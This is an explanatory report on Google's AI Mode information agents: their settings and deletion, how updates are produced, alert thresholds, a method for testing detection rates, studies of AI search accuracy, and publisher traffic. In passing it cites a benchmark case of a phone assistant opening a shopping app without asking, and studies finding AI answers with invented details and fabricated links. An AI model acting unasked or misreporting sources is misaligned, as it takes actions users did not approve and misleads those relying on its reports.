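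Turning off Search Services History prevents Google from training generative AI models on a user's future activity, except for feedback. If a user marks a bad response with a thumbs-down, Google receives the latest query and its results along with the comment. An agent probably depends on this history, so turning it off is awkward for anyone who has one. A new control may let users keep their history on and still block training. *You can soon block Google's AI from training on your Search history* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported on 30 November that such a control was coming "eventually".

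### Age limits and accounts from work or school

Google does not appear to have published an age limit for information agents. Only people aged 18 or over can use personalisation in AI Mode or connect Gmail or Photos, and connecting them requires a personal Google Account. Parents manage the history settings of supervised children's accounts through Google's Family Link app.

People with an account from an employer or school may have to ask an administrator to turn on Search services. The administrator can also make Search history unavailable, and users might then be unable to manage an agent. Google does not use Search history from school accounts to train generative AI models, but on the page where it states this, it makes no such general promise about work accounts.

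### What deletion removes, and when

Turning off an agent, deleting its conversation and disconnecting an app remove different things.

| Action | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the agent | Updates stop | The conversation and saved history |
| Delete the conversation in AI Mode history | Updates stop and the conversation goes | A copy in My Activity, for less than 24 hours |
| Turn off Search Services History | Google saves no new Search activity to the account | Past history, which Google can still use |
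| Choose "Turn off and delete activity" | Google also deletes the past activity the user selects | Activity the user did not select |
| Turn off Personalized Recommendations | Search stops personalising recommendations | All saved history |
| Disconnect Gmail or Photos | Search services lose access to the app | Data from the app already in Search history |

Google Account holders can view and delete their records on the My Activity page, including the last copy if they don't want to wait for it to disappear. A conversation that began with an AI summary above ordinary search results may leave two entries, one for the original search and one for the move into AI Mode. Deleting the AI Mode conversation does not delete the original search.

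Google keeps model training data for up to four years. Deleting the history presumably does not remove this data, because Google has already disconnected it from the account. A user who wants to stop a sensitive agent should turn it off, delete the conversation and any original search, and check My Activity the next day. If Gmail was connected, the user should disconnect it before deleting the history, so that Search cannot add more inbox data afterwards.

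## How a request becomes an update

Suppose a basketball fan types this into AI Mode: "Keep me updated on A'ja Wilson's next signature sneaker. Tell me when she announces it, and again when I can buy it in a women's size 9 for $140 or less." The system has to interpret the request, search, work out what is new since the last search, decide whether that meets the fan's conditions, merge reports of the same event, write the update and send it. Google has explained how AI Mode searches and listed the material that information agents watch, but it has published almost nothing about the steps between finding a page and sending an update. The best guide to those steps is research on similar systems.

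### Interpreting the request

The fan has set two conditions that need different evidence. A news story or a post by Wilson can show that the first is met, but checking the second requires a shop's price and stock for one size. The wording also leaves unclear whether a new colour of Wilson's current shoe counts as her "next" sneaker, and whether $140 includes delivery.

Google has not disclosed what an agent keeps from the request. The agent could save the fan's words and have a model reread them at every check, or it could turn them into a fixed list of conditions at the start. Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* describes an experimental system, SentinelStep, that works the second way. SentinelStep splits a monitoring task into the actions that collect information, the condition that ends the task and the interval between checks. Users see all three and can change them before monitoring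 begins. Users of Google's agents have to rely on the confirmation message and the first few updates to judge how an agent interpreted their request.

### Searching the web and Google's own data

AI Mode runs many related searches at once, a method Google calls query fan-out. In an example from Google's guide for website owners, someone asks "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", and the model might search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals", among other things. For the sneaker, it might look for shops that stock size 9, the manufacturer's release dates and interviews with Wilson. Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, has said a single request can trigger tens, hundreds or even thousands of searches, according to Rijo.

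Google's ranking systems then fetch pages from the Search index, the company's stored record of the web, and the model writes its answer from those pages. An information agent needs a similar step because a model's training ends before the events that users want to hear about.

Google has not confirmed that an agent repeats the whole fan-out at every check. Agents are part of AI Mode, so they probably use the same search system, but running a thousand searches every few minutes to track one pair of shoes would be wasteful. A few searches would probably be enough once the agent has found where the news is likely to appear.

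These searches draw partly on the open web. In May, Google listed blogs, news sites and social posts as sources, and Stein added forums in September. A page can appear in AI Mode only if Google has indexed it and can show an extract from it in ordinary results. That normally rules out private groups and pages behind a login, so if Wilson told only a fan club about her shoe, the agent couldn't find the news until somebody repeated it in public.

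The rest comes from Google's own databases. The Shopping Graph matters most for the fan's second condition because its listings give prices and stock. Google's real-time finance data could answer a request about a share price, and its sports data could answer one about a match result. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) also names the Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things, as a source for AI Mode. The Knowledge Graph could help an agent tell A'ja Wilson from other people called Wilson.

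Google has not specified how much weight each kind of source carries in an update (PPC Land, 2026). The index that AI Mode uses is also disputed. Rijo describes experiments by DEJAN, a marketing agency, which suggested in 2025 that AI Mode relies on FastSearch, an internal Google system that is faster than full Search but returns lower-quality results. Google has not confirmed this. If DEJAN is right and agents also use FastSearch, a person searching by hand could find a page the agent missed.

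### Which Gemini model reads the results

Google has changed the models in AI Mode several times since it announced information agents. Schwartz covered most of the subscriber options as they arrived, in *Gemini 3.7 Flash rolling out in Google Search* (2026), *Google Search's AI Mode Gains Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* (2026). Kanchwala's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Carbon To AI Mode In Search* (2026) covers the model that Google limited to Ultra. Stein's *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026) announced the current default.

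| Model | In AI Mode from | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | Everyone, as the default |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14 August | Pro and Ultra, in English, as an option |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | Pro and Ultra, as an option |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Early November | Ultra, as an option |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November | Everyone, as the default |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 December | Pro and Ultra, as an option |

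Even this list may be incomplete. Rijo notes that people who tested AI Mode in August described its usual default model as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had not announced as the default.

Google does not appear to have said which model runs the agents, or whether a subscriber's choice in the menu affects them. They seem most likely to use the default model, since an agent works when nobody is there to choose and has to be cheap to run. If so, the fan's agent, if created in October, switched to Hydrogen in November without any change to the request. According to Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026), Google described Hydrogen as better at following instructions and at addressing each part of a question. That should help with a request that combines a size, a price and two stages. If the model did change, an agent's record from before the switch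 is weak evidence of how it will behave now.

### Finding what is new and merging duplicates

To report what is new, an agent has to remember something about its earlier checks. What it must remember depends on how the request is worded, as *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) shows with 100 monitoring tasks on ten imitation websites. In one kind of task, the agent should alert the user when a post passes 100 likes, which it can tell from a single look at the page. In another, it should alert the user when the post gets 100 more likes, so it also needs the starting number. OpenAI's older GPT-4o completed 50 percent of the first kind and 23 percent of the second when it had a tool for detecting changes to a page. The newer GPT-5.4 completed 64 and 77 percent, so relative wording did not handicap it, at least in tasks that lasted ten minutes.

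Google has not disclosed what its agents remember or for how long, which matters for a request to watch for a "price drop." If an agent compares each price only with the one from its last check, it may miss the overall drop when a shoe falls from $160 to $139 a dollar at a time. The fan's "$140 or less" avoids this problem because the agent needs only the current price.

The agent must then determine whether a new page meets the condition. A blogger's mock-up of Wilson's next shoe could look like an announcement. Google warns on its help page that AI Mode may misinterpret web content or miss context. When confidence in an answer is low, AI Mode may show plain links instead. Google has not said whether an agent does the same or sends nothing.

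Once Wilson announces the shoe, dozens of sites may report it within an hour. The fan wants one update, so the agent has to recognise that all those articles describe the same event. It also has to recognise that an article about the shoe going on sale reports the second event the fan asked for, even though the article will share most of its words with the earlier ones. In Google's demonstration the agent sent separate notifications for the announcement and the sale, so the system can distinguish them at least sometimes, but how it does so is unknown.

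Google has disclosed more about the last two steps, the summary with links and the notification from the Google app.

### Where the delay comes from

After an event, somebody has to publish the information, Google has to discover it, the agent has to make its next check, and the system has to decide to notify the user. Each step can delay the update, although in June Stein promised updates "the moment new info is available", according to PPC Land.

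Suppose a shop puts the shoes on sale at 10:00. Its product data reaches Google at 10:20, the agent next checks at 10:45 and the update goes out at 10:46. More than half of the delay comes from waiting for the check, so more frequent checks would help. But if the only shop with size 9 is a small one whose page Google does not revisit for three days, the fan would still get the update three days late, even if the agent checked every minute.

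How quickly the agent can report news depends heavily on who publishes it. According to Google's guidance for site owners, crawling, Google's process for visiting pages, can take from a few days to a few weeks after an owner requests it. Google probably discovers changes on large news sites much sooner, and shops can send it product data directly through its Merchant Center service.

The model's working time matters much less. In Maldaner and colleagues' ten-minute tasks, when GPT-5.4 succeeded, it typically finished 40 to 50 seconds after the event. The decision to notify could take longer, for example if the system waits for a second source or combines several items into one message. Google has not disclosed whether it does either.

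### What frequent checking costs

Checking every 15 minutes means 96 checks a day for one request, or 2,880 over 30 days. Nearly all of them will find nothing about Wilson's shoe. If each check involves just ten searches, Google has to run 960 searches a day.

The model also has to read the results. Kanchwala reported that developers pay $2 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for Gemini 4 Carbon. At that price, a check that reads 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 English words, would cost two cents. With 96 checks, a day would cost $1.92 and a month $57.60, not counting searches or writing updates. One check a day would cost 60 cents a month. Google pays its own costs rather than the developer price, and it probably uses a cheaper model. But even a tenth of $57.60 would be $5.76 a month for each request, on a feature that many people use without paying.

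A cheaper design is to use the model only when something has changed. Maldaner and colleagues compared two versions of the same agent on 100 tasks. One could pause for a chosen time and then look at the page itself. The other had a tool that compared the page's text with an earlier copy every second and consulted the model only about new differences. With GPT-5.4, the median task cost $0.23 with the tool and $1.17 without it. The version with the tool also completed more tasks, 75 compared with 68.

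The gap grew when the researchers stretched the tasks to as long as 40 minutes. The pausing agent cost $4.65 per task and completed 56, while the one with the change detector cost $0.48 and completed 69. The pausing agent reacted faster when it succeeded, taking 39 seconds compared with 55, but most of its failures happened because it stopped early. In some shorter tasks, it had stopped after noting that the event had not happened.

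*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for agents that operate a computer. A watcher estimates the probability that something important has changed on the screen, and fixed rules wake the main agent when that probability is high enough. A maximum waiting time limits the damage if the watcher misses a change. SentinelStep checks at regular intervals but adjusts them to the task, so it checks an inbox more often than quarterly earnings. It also saves the agent's state after the first check and returns to it each time, which stops the record of a long task from growing too large for the model. In Microsoft Research's early tests, SentinelStep raised the success rate on two-hour tasks from 5.6 to 38.9 percent, so most attempts still failed.

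Google could also save money by comparing each new page it crawls for Search with everyone's standing requests, instead of repeatedly rerunning every request. One article about Wilson's shoe could then trigger updates for thousands of fans. Stein's phrase "continuously check" fits either method, and Google has not disclosed which it uses.

### When to send an update

An agent can rarely be certain that a page is relevant, so it needs a threshold, a level of confidence above which it sends an update. With a low threshold, it catches more events but interrupts the user more often. Two measures of the result are the detection rate, which is the share of relevant events the agent reports, and precision, which is the share of its updates that are relevant.

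Suppose ten relevant events happen in a month. With a low threshold, the agent sends 30 updates and catches nine of the ten events, so its detection rate is 90 percent and its precision is 30 percent. With a high threshold, it sends eight updates, six of them relevant, so its detection rate falls to 60 percent and its precision rises to 75 percent. The user gets two irrelevant updates instead of 21, but misses four events instead of one.

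The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that an item is relevant, *M* the cost to the user of missing a relevant item, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent costs *p* × *M* on average, and sending costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. Sending is better when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the fan thinks missing the shoe is four times as bad as a pointless notification, the agent should send anything with more than a 20 percent chance of being relevant. For news of local restaurants, where the two mistakes may be about equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. For a parent who thinks missing a cot recall is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it is 1 percent.

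Google has not disclosed its threshold for sending an update or whether the threshold varies between requests, and it appears to offer no way to set it. Users can try to get more updates by adding "include credible rumours" to the request, or fewer by adding "only when the manufacturer confirms it". Google's interests may also differ from the user's. It has a reason to be strict, because false alarms annoy people and may lead them to turn notifications off, whereas they seldom notice a missed event. But it also has a reason to send more updates, because notifications bring people back to the Google app.

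### Earlier research on filtering and alerts

Researchers worked on these problems long before language models could write the updates. In the late 1990s, a programme called topic detection and tracking had computers look for the first report of a new event in a stream of news and then follow later reports about it. In 2013, TREC, a long-running series of search technology evaluations, began a related evaluation of systems that monitored protests, accidents and natural disasters.

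In 2016 this work became TREC's real-time summarization track, which *Automatic text summarization* (2019) describes. Each system watched a sample of Twitter posts for ten days and pushed those relevant to a list of interests to the phones of human assessors. The organisers grouped posts with essentially the same information, much as an information agent has to group thirty articles about one shoe. They also had to decide how heavily to penalise lateness. To help with that choice, *The Effects of Latency Penalties in Evaluating Push Notification Systems* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed the previous year's entries under different penalties.

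In 2016, the organisers included a baseline system called Silent, which never sent anything and earned credit for every day on which nothing relevant happened. *EveTAR* (2017) ran it on a collection of Arabic tweets. The best conventional system beat Silent throughout, but Silent scored higher on the part of the collection with more of these empty days than on the rest.

More recent work treats silence as a decision that an agent can get wrong. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of phone assistants, counts both "false passivity", when the assistant should have helped and didn't, and "unwarranted intervention". In one unwarranted intervention, an assistant assumed without evidence that the user wanted to shop, and opened a shopping app without asking. *PRISM* (2026) sets its threshold by how harmful false alarms are compared with misses, as in the formula above, but also estimates how much the user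 needs help. It uses slower reasoning only for cases close to the threshold. In its tests, it produced fewer false alarms than simpler designs with the same detection rate.

Timing matters as well as relevance. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes earlier research by Eric Horvitz that weighed a message's urgency and the expected delay against the disruption of interrupting someone. Other studies it cites found that holding notifications until a break between tasks can reduce frustration. Waiting would suit restaurant news, but a fan could miss out on the shoes. *Time and Space* (2026) proposes sending a reminder only if a deadline is near, the matter is unfinished and the benefit of acting outweighs the disruption. It leaves others to set values for the benefit and the disruption, which is the hardest part.

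Most evidence for such designs comes from constructed examples, replayed data and short simulations, according to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a review of the field. Better scores on those tests do not show that the alerts leave people better off. Real monitoring is hard to test because the events do not repeat. Microsoft Research gives the example of a GitHub project reaching 10,000 stars (bookmarks from users), which happens only once, so an agent that misses it cannot try again.

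## What early users found, and how to test an agent

In June 2026, Lifehacker published one of the few hands-on tests of an information agent, by the technology journalist David Nield. He asked the agent for updates on scores and standings at the football World Cup, then under way, but it sent nothing over a day of matches. A request for a daily summary at a set time did work. Nield cautioned that agents were working for other people and that he might have run into an isolated bug.

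World Cup results should have been easy to track, because hundreds of sites publish them within minutes and Google lists sports data among its agents' sources. Nield knew that teams had been playing, so he could tell that the agent had failed when it sent nothing. Someone waiting for a sneaker announcement could not have told, because they wouldn't have known whether there had been one.

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The group stage had 72 matches in 17 days, or about four a day. If an agent has an independent 30 percent chance of missing each result, it will miss all four on fewer than one day in a hundred (0.3⁴ = 0.0081). Even an agent that misses half of all results would miss all four on only about 6 percent of days. Something probably kept Nield's agent from sending any scores. AI Mode may never have set up the monitoring, or the agent may have found the scores and filtered them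 out each time. Blocked notifications are a less likely cause because the daily summary got through, assuming it arrived the same way.

### How much other accounts can establish

The main favourable evidence from users is Nield's second-hand remark about other people's agents. The sneaker demonstration that Android Authority described shows what the feature can do on an example Google chose. Schwartz covered the September release but reported no tests of his own. Detailed accounts from people who got the feature free in the autumn seem scarce.

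Even users who sincerely praise an agent usually leave out the most important number, which is how many relevant items it missed. A user who writes "it told me about three new restaurants" doesn't know whether four restaurants opened or twelve, because nobody sends them a list of the others.

Three successes are also weak evidence when the user knows how many events occurred. An agent that catches only 37 percent of events will catch three in a row about one time in 20. One failure proves that agents can fail, but it is equally weak evidence of how often they do. People are also more likely to write about a striking success or a complete failure than about an agent that did a fair job for a month.

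The June accounts are also old. Google has since opened the feature to everyone and changed AI Mode's default model, and it may have fixed the problem Nield had. His experience is best read as a warning that an agent can fail completely on an easy subject without telling the user.

### Asking for a daily summary instead

Nield's workaround is useful even when ordinary alerts work, because it lets users notice a failure. If a summary is due every evening at nine and hasn't arrived by ten, something is wrong.

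A request along these lines makes the most of it:

> Every day at 9 p.m. Chicago time, send me the final score of every World Cup match from the last 48 hours, and the current group standings. Start with the number of matches. If there were none, send a message saying so.

Asking for 48 hours means each result should appear in two summaries, which is somewhat repetitive, but if one evening's message omits a match or never arrives, the next one may still include it. The user can compare the number at the top with the fixture list to see whether any matches are missing. Without that check, a summary with three results looks complete to anyone who doesn't know there were four matches.

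The instruction to write on empty days is the most important part, because without it an evening of silence would again be ambiguous.

It is unclear whether Google treats such a request as an information agent or as another kind of scheduled task. Before Nield's test there was little evidence that AI Mode would follow a schedule, and one success does not show that it always will. The user should check that the confirmation repeats the time, then see whether the first two or three summaries arrive.

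A daily summary works for subjects that can wait a day, such as a housing bill or new restaurants, but not for limited-edition sneakers.

### A two-week test

钛媒体's *谷歌搜索开始“盯梢”*, a Chinese technology outlet's commentary on the June launch, predicted that users would lose trust in agents that misread their conditions or report too late. An agent that misreads a condition even slightly will either send too many useless messages or miss the changes that matter. People also expect an agent to be faster than refreshing a page themselves, so a summary that arrives half a day after everyone knows the news has little value. A good test should therefore count missed, late and wrong updates separately, because an agent can do well on one measure and badly on another.

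The test needs a subject with a complete public record kept by someone other than Google. Food recalls in the United States are a good example. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the recalls it publicises on its website and emails subscribers. The emails show roughly when each notice came out. A careful user might rely on them instead of an agent, so the test also shows whether the agent adds anything. Sports results and new versions of well-known software would work too. Apartment listings are unsuitable because no single site lists them all.

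The following test assumes the user has sent this request: "Alert me whenever the FDA posts a new food recall. Do not repeat a recall you have already sent me."

1. Before starting, write down what counts as an event. If a company adds more products to a recall a week later, is that a new event or a repeat? Either answer will do, but deciding afterwards makes it tempting to choose the one that flatters the agent.
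2. Create the agent, save its confirmation and make sure the phone allows notifications.
3. For two weeks, log each recall from the FDA's emails, with the time. Never build this list from the agent's updates or from news that AI Mode turns up, because events that Google has missed would then be missing from the list as well.
4. Log every update separately, with its arrival time, its main facts and its link.
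5. Wait two more days for late updates about recalls from the last few days, then check the log against the FDA's website and match the two lists.

The user should not change the request during the test. Adding "only national brands" after five days, for example, creates a different task, so the results from before and after the change can't be counted as one test.

A few invented lines show what the combined log might look like.

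| FDA notice | Time of notice | Agent's update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut butter | Monday 10:05 | Monday 10:40 | Reported after 35 minutes |
| Frozen soup | Tuesday 15:30 | None | Missed |
| Bagged salad | Wednesday 09:15 | Thursday 14:20 | Reported after 29 hours |
| None | – | Thursday 16:00, an article about last year's recalls | Irrelevant |

#### Missed events and irrelevant updates

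If the FDA posts 20 recalls during the two weeks and the agent reports 14 of them, each in its own update, its detection rate (the share of events reported) is 14 / 20, or 70 percent. If the agent also sends four updates that aren't about a new recall, its precision (the share of updates that are relevant) is 14 / 18, or 78 percent.

A user can expect this agent to miss about three in ten recalls, and roughly one in five of its notifications to be a waste of time. A user who judged the agent only by its notifications would not see the missed recalls and might think it was quite good.

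If one update covers several recalls, the user should count each recall separately. Otherwise an agent that sends one long message a day would appear to have reported very little. A repeat of an earlier recall counts as irrelevant, because the request ruled out repeats.

Twenty events give only a rough answer. If the agent catches 14 of them, its long-run detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval), so the test can't distinguish it from an agent that catches 15 or 16. The test can rule out a detection rate as high as 95 percent, because an agent that good would catch 14 or fewer only about three times in 10,000.

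Those calculations treat the events as independent, which they may not be. If six recalls come from one contaminated ingredient and the agent misses all six, the misses may come from a single mistake.

#### Late updates

In a June post that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, Stein promised immediate updates, but users can decide to accept a longer delay, depending on what they will do with the news. For a food recall, the limit might be 24 hours.

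Suppose nine of the 14 reported recalls in the example reached the user within an hour, two later the same day and three after more than a day. The agent then reported 11 of the 20 events within 24 hours, a detection rate of 55 percent.

An average delay can be misleading because it leaves out the events that the agent never reported. An agent could even improve its average by missing the difficult events. The median delay for the 14 reported recalls is under an hour, but the median for all 20 is several hours if the six missed recalls are counted as later than all the others.

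#### Wrong details

A relevant, prompt update can still be wrong. For a recall, the user compares the product, lot numbers and reason in each update with those in the notice. If two of the 14 relevant updates give the wrong lot numbers, 14 percent of them contain an error that could lead someone to eat the recalled food.

If both of those arrived within 24 hours, only nine of the 20 recalls (45 percent) produced an update that was both on time and right, even though the agent's detection rate was 70 percent.

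#### Finding out why the agent failed

The pattern of misses can suggest a cause. If the agent reported everything in the first week and nothing in the second, it has probably stopped, and the user can look for it in AI Mode history. If it missed only small local producers, Google may be slow to find pages about them. Misses with no pattern may mean the agent found the notices but its threshold for sending an update was too high.

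To check, the user can ask AI Mode an ordinary question about a missed recall, such as "Has the FDA posted a recall of frozen soup this week?" If AI Mode finds the notice, Google could find the information by then, so the agent more likely missed it when checking or found it but didn't send an alert. Rewording the request may help. If AI Mode can't find the notice either, rewording is unlikely to help and the user needs another source. It is best to wait until the end of the two weeks to ask, in case the question affects the agent.

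A good result on one subject may not carry over to another. An agent that catches 19 recalls out of 20 could still be poor at finding new pop-up restaurants, because the FDA announces recalls on one official site in a regular format, whereas a restaurant may first appear in somebody's social post. When the subject a user wants monitored comes up too rarely to test, such as the recall of one model of cot, the closest substitute is a broader request that should draw on the same sources, such as all recalls of children's products.

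### What silence means

Once the user knows the agent's detection rate and how likely the event was in the first place, they can work out how reassured to be when the agent sends no alert.

Suppose an event has a 30 percent chance of having happened by now, and an agent catches 70 percent of events. In 1,000 such situations, the event happens 300 times. The agent reports 210 of those and misses 90. In the other 700, nothing happens and the agent correctly reports nothing. The user therefore hears nothing 790 times, and in 90 of those, or about 11 percent, the event has happened.

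As a formula, let *p* be the chance that the event has happened, before taking the agent's silence into account, and *d* the detection rate. The chance that it happened despite the silence is

*p* × (1 − *d*) / [*p* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

With *p* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.7, this is 0.09 / 0.79, or 11 percent. With *d* = 0.95, it is 0.015 / 0.715, or about 2 percent. The formula leaves out false alarms because it assumes that the user opens each update and ignores those about something else. It also assumes that the agent has had time to report, so silence five minutes after an expected announcement means very little.

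| Chance of the event beforehand | After silence, 70 percent detection | After silence, 95 percent detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.6 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 30 percent | 11 percent | 2 percent |
| 80 percent | 55 percent | 17 percent |

The bottom row covers events the user already expects. If a shop restocks a jacket in four weeks out of five and the weaker agent sends no alert one week, the jacket is still more likely than not to have been in stock. The user would do better to look at the shop's page. Nield's test is the extreme case, because the chance that World Cup teams had played that day was 100 percent and the agent's silence could not lower it.

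An agent's silence about a rare event looks reassuring mainly because the event was unlikely anyway. If a cot has a 1 percent chance of being recalled during the year, and the agent catches 70 percent of recalls, then a year without an alert lowers the estimated chance that it was recalled to 0.3 percent, or about one in 330. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm a missed alert could do. It would be more than low enough for a restaurant opening, but a parent can remove most of the remaining doubt about a cot by typing its model number into the regulator's website.

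A two-week test can also make an agent's silence months later seem more reliable than it is, since the agent may have stopped in the meantime. Suppose an agent catches 95 percent of events while running, but there is a one in ten chance that it has stopped. Its overall detection rate is then 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent. If the agent is silent about the event with a 30 percent chance, the probability that the event happened anyway is now about 6 percent instead of 2. A regular summary removes much of this extra doubt, because a recent message shows that the agent was still running a day ago.

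A second tool also helps. If it also catches 70 percent of events and its failures are independent of the agent's, the 11 percent falls to about 4 percent when both report nothing.

### Errors in AI search answers

Most research on wrong answers from AI search concerns single questions. The studies below did not test information agents, so their error rates don't measure an agent's precision. But agents are likely to make similar mistakes, because their updates are also short texts that a language model writes from web pages.

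*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC in October 2025, is the largest study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. They judged about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and separation of opinion from fact, and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems such as missing or misleading attributions in 31 percent of answers. Twenty percent had major accuracy errors, including invented details and outdated information.

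Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers. Most of the gap came from sourcing: 72 percent of its answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with less than 25 percent for each of the other assistants. The broadcasters tested the Gemini assistant, not AI Mode, which has its own search system and displays links differently. When Reuters reported the study, it cited an earlier statement on Gemini's website that Google welcomes feedback to improve the product, which neither disputes nor explains the findings.

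Links were also the weak point in a test by Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), they gave eight AI search tools an extract from each of 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, and more than half of Gemini's answers cited invented or broken addresses. Few people search by pasting in a paragraph, but the test measured how well the tools match text to the right page, which every update depends on.

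In April 2026, The New York Times published a test closer to Google Search. Oumi, an AI company, ran 4,326 searches for the newspaper and checked the AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's ordinary results. The questions came from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions that each have one correct answer. The summaries were right 85 percent of the time in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer Gemini model.

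Over the same months, the share of correct answers whose linked pages did not fully support them rose from 37 to 56 percent, which made the links less useful for checking. Google objected that the study had serious flaws, that SimpleQA contains errors and that its questions are unlike what people search for. The last objection matters for agents too, because they have to report recent changes and SimpleQA's questions are about settled facts.

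An accuracy of 91 percent for one fact could also mean a lower accuracy for a whole update. An update about an apartment might give the rent, address, number of bedrooms, move-in date and pet policy. If each of these five facts had a 91 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, all five would be right only 62 percent of the time. This estimate is pessimistic, because facts copied from one clear listing would probably be right or wrong together.

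All three studies predate the Gemini 4 models now in AI Mode, and accuracy has probably improved since. The 2025 figures in particular should not be read as current error rates. The kinds of error the studies found are still worth looking for, especially old information and links that do not support the text.

Outdated information is the most awkward of these for a service meant to report what is new. In 2025, a reporter asked AI Mode what to order at a San Francisco restaurant, according to The Nightly's *Google launches AI mode for search*. It suggested dishes, although Google Maps showed that the restaurant had closed permanently. When he asked again later, its answer reflected the closure. This was one question to an early version, but an agent could make the same mistake by announcing a "new" restaurant based on an old page.

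### Checking an update

Google advises people to check important information from AI Mode in more than one place by opening the links and trying other search results. It also suggests asking several versions of a question. Three steps are usually enough to check an update from an agent.

1. Open the link and find the sentence or figure that supports the update. If the agent reports a recall of peanut butter with certain lot numbers, those numbers should be on the page. A link to the right website but the wrong page confirms nothing.
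2. Check when the event happened as well as when the page appeared. News sites often update old articles, and a story dated today may describe a recall from March. For prices and stock, the only date that counts is now, so look at the shop's page before setting off to buy anything.
3. Find the first source, which for a recall is the company or the regulator. Ten articles that all repeat one press release, or one mistaken post, are still a single source. If nobody links to an original and a search can't find one, treat the update as a rumour.

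For a restaurant opening, the first step is often enough, plus a phone call before a long journey. For an update about medicine, money or a legal deadline, the user should take all three steps and act on the original document, not the agent's summary.

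## What site owners can control and measure

The site that supplied the information in an update gets a visit when a user follows the link to check it, but a user who trusts the summary may never open the link.

Someone waiting for a sold-out jacket might open the shop's page ten times before it is back in stock, but with an agent they may visit only once, after the update. The shop loses nine visits on which it couldn't have sold the jacket, and it may gain a sale if the buyer would otherwise have given up. A news site that earns money from adverts on each page loses nine-tenths of its income from a reader who goes from ten visits to one.

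Google says its AI features help people find websites. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* cites the links the company has added inside AI answers and the previews that encourage people to click them. In June, Search Engine Journal made a more cautious case for agents, saying their notifications "could still bring traffic" because they include links. An agent might also send readers to a page on the day it appears, before they would have thought to search again.

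PPC Land was more sceptical, warning that an update may leave out publishers that a user would have found by searching manually. Marie Haynes, a marketing consultant quoted by PPC Land in May, said that site owners now optimise for "a single snapshot in time", the moment of a search, and would have to optimise for continuous tracking instead. Many publishers worry that readers who get the answer from a summary have no reason to visit their sites.

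### What click studies have found

Nobody appears to have published figures on clicks from information agents' updates. The best evidence comes from the AI Overviews above ordinary search results.

Researchers at the Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. As Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, about 18 percent of the group's searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. On visits to those with an Overview, they clicked a source cited in it about 1 percent of the time.

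Google may show Overviews mainly for questions that need fewer clicks anyway. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the length and wording of each search and for individual habits, but they make no claim about cause. They collected the results pages in April, at least ten days after the searches, so some people may have seen a different page from the one collected.

Google did not immediately respond when Fortune asked about the study (Nolan, 2025). It disputes that Overviews have reduced web traffic (Business Today, 2025). In its 2025 guidance for site owners, Google also argued that clicks from pages with Overviews are "higher quality" because those visitors are more likely to spend longer on the site.

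*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) has since tested both points in a randomised experiment. For two weeks, 1,065 Americans used a browser extension that left Google unchanged for one group and hid the Overviews from another, moving the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for those who did not. The Overview therefore cut clicks by about 38 percent, which the researchers later revised to 39.8 percent. On searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the Overviews caused the difference.

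The loss came almost entirely from Overviews at the very top of the page. Clicks on adverts did not change measurably. In a later summary, *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen found no evidence that the visits were better, since people who clicked after seeing an Overview spent about as long on websites as the others. The experiment covered only desktop users of Chrome, but it is stronger evidence than Google's statement, for which Google published no data.

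Some sites may still gain. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), a study of Wikipedia, contrasts its results with earlier research that found more engagement on Reddit. It suggests that the effect depends on how visible the summaries make a publisher.

On 1 December 2026 Google began showing site owners their clicks from AI features. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports Google's statement that these features send "billions of clicks to the web every week". Google also said that half of the sites appearing in them daily have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. The click-through rate is the share of impressions (times Google shows someone a link to the site) that lead to a click.

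The first outside checks were less favourable. In *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR In 10-Site Check* (Southern, 2026), the combined click-through rate from AI features was well below the rate from web search. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) wrote that Google's claim did not hold for most of the websites he checked, though he didn't consider them a fair sample of the web.

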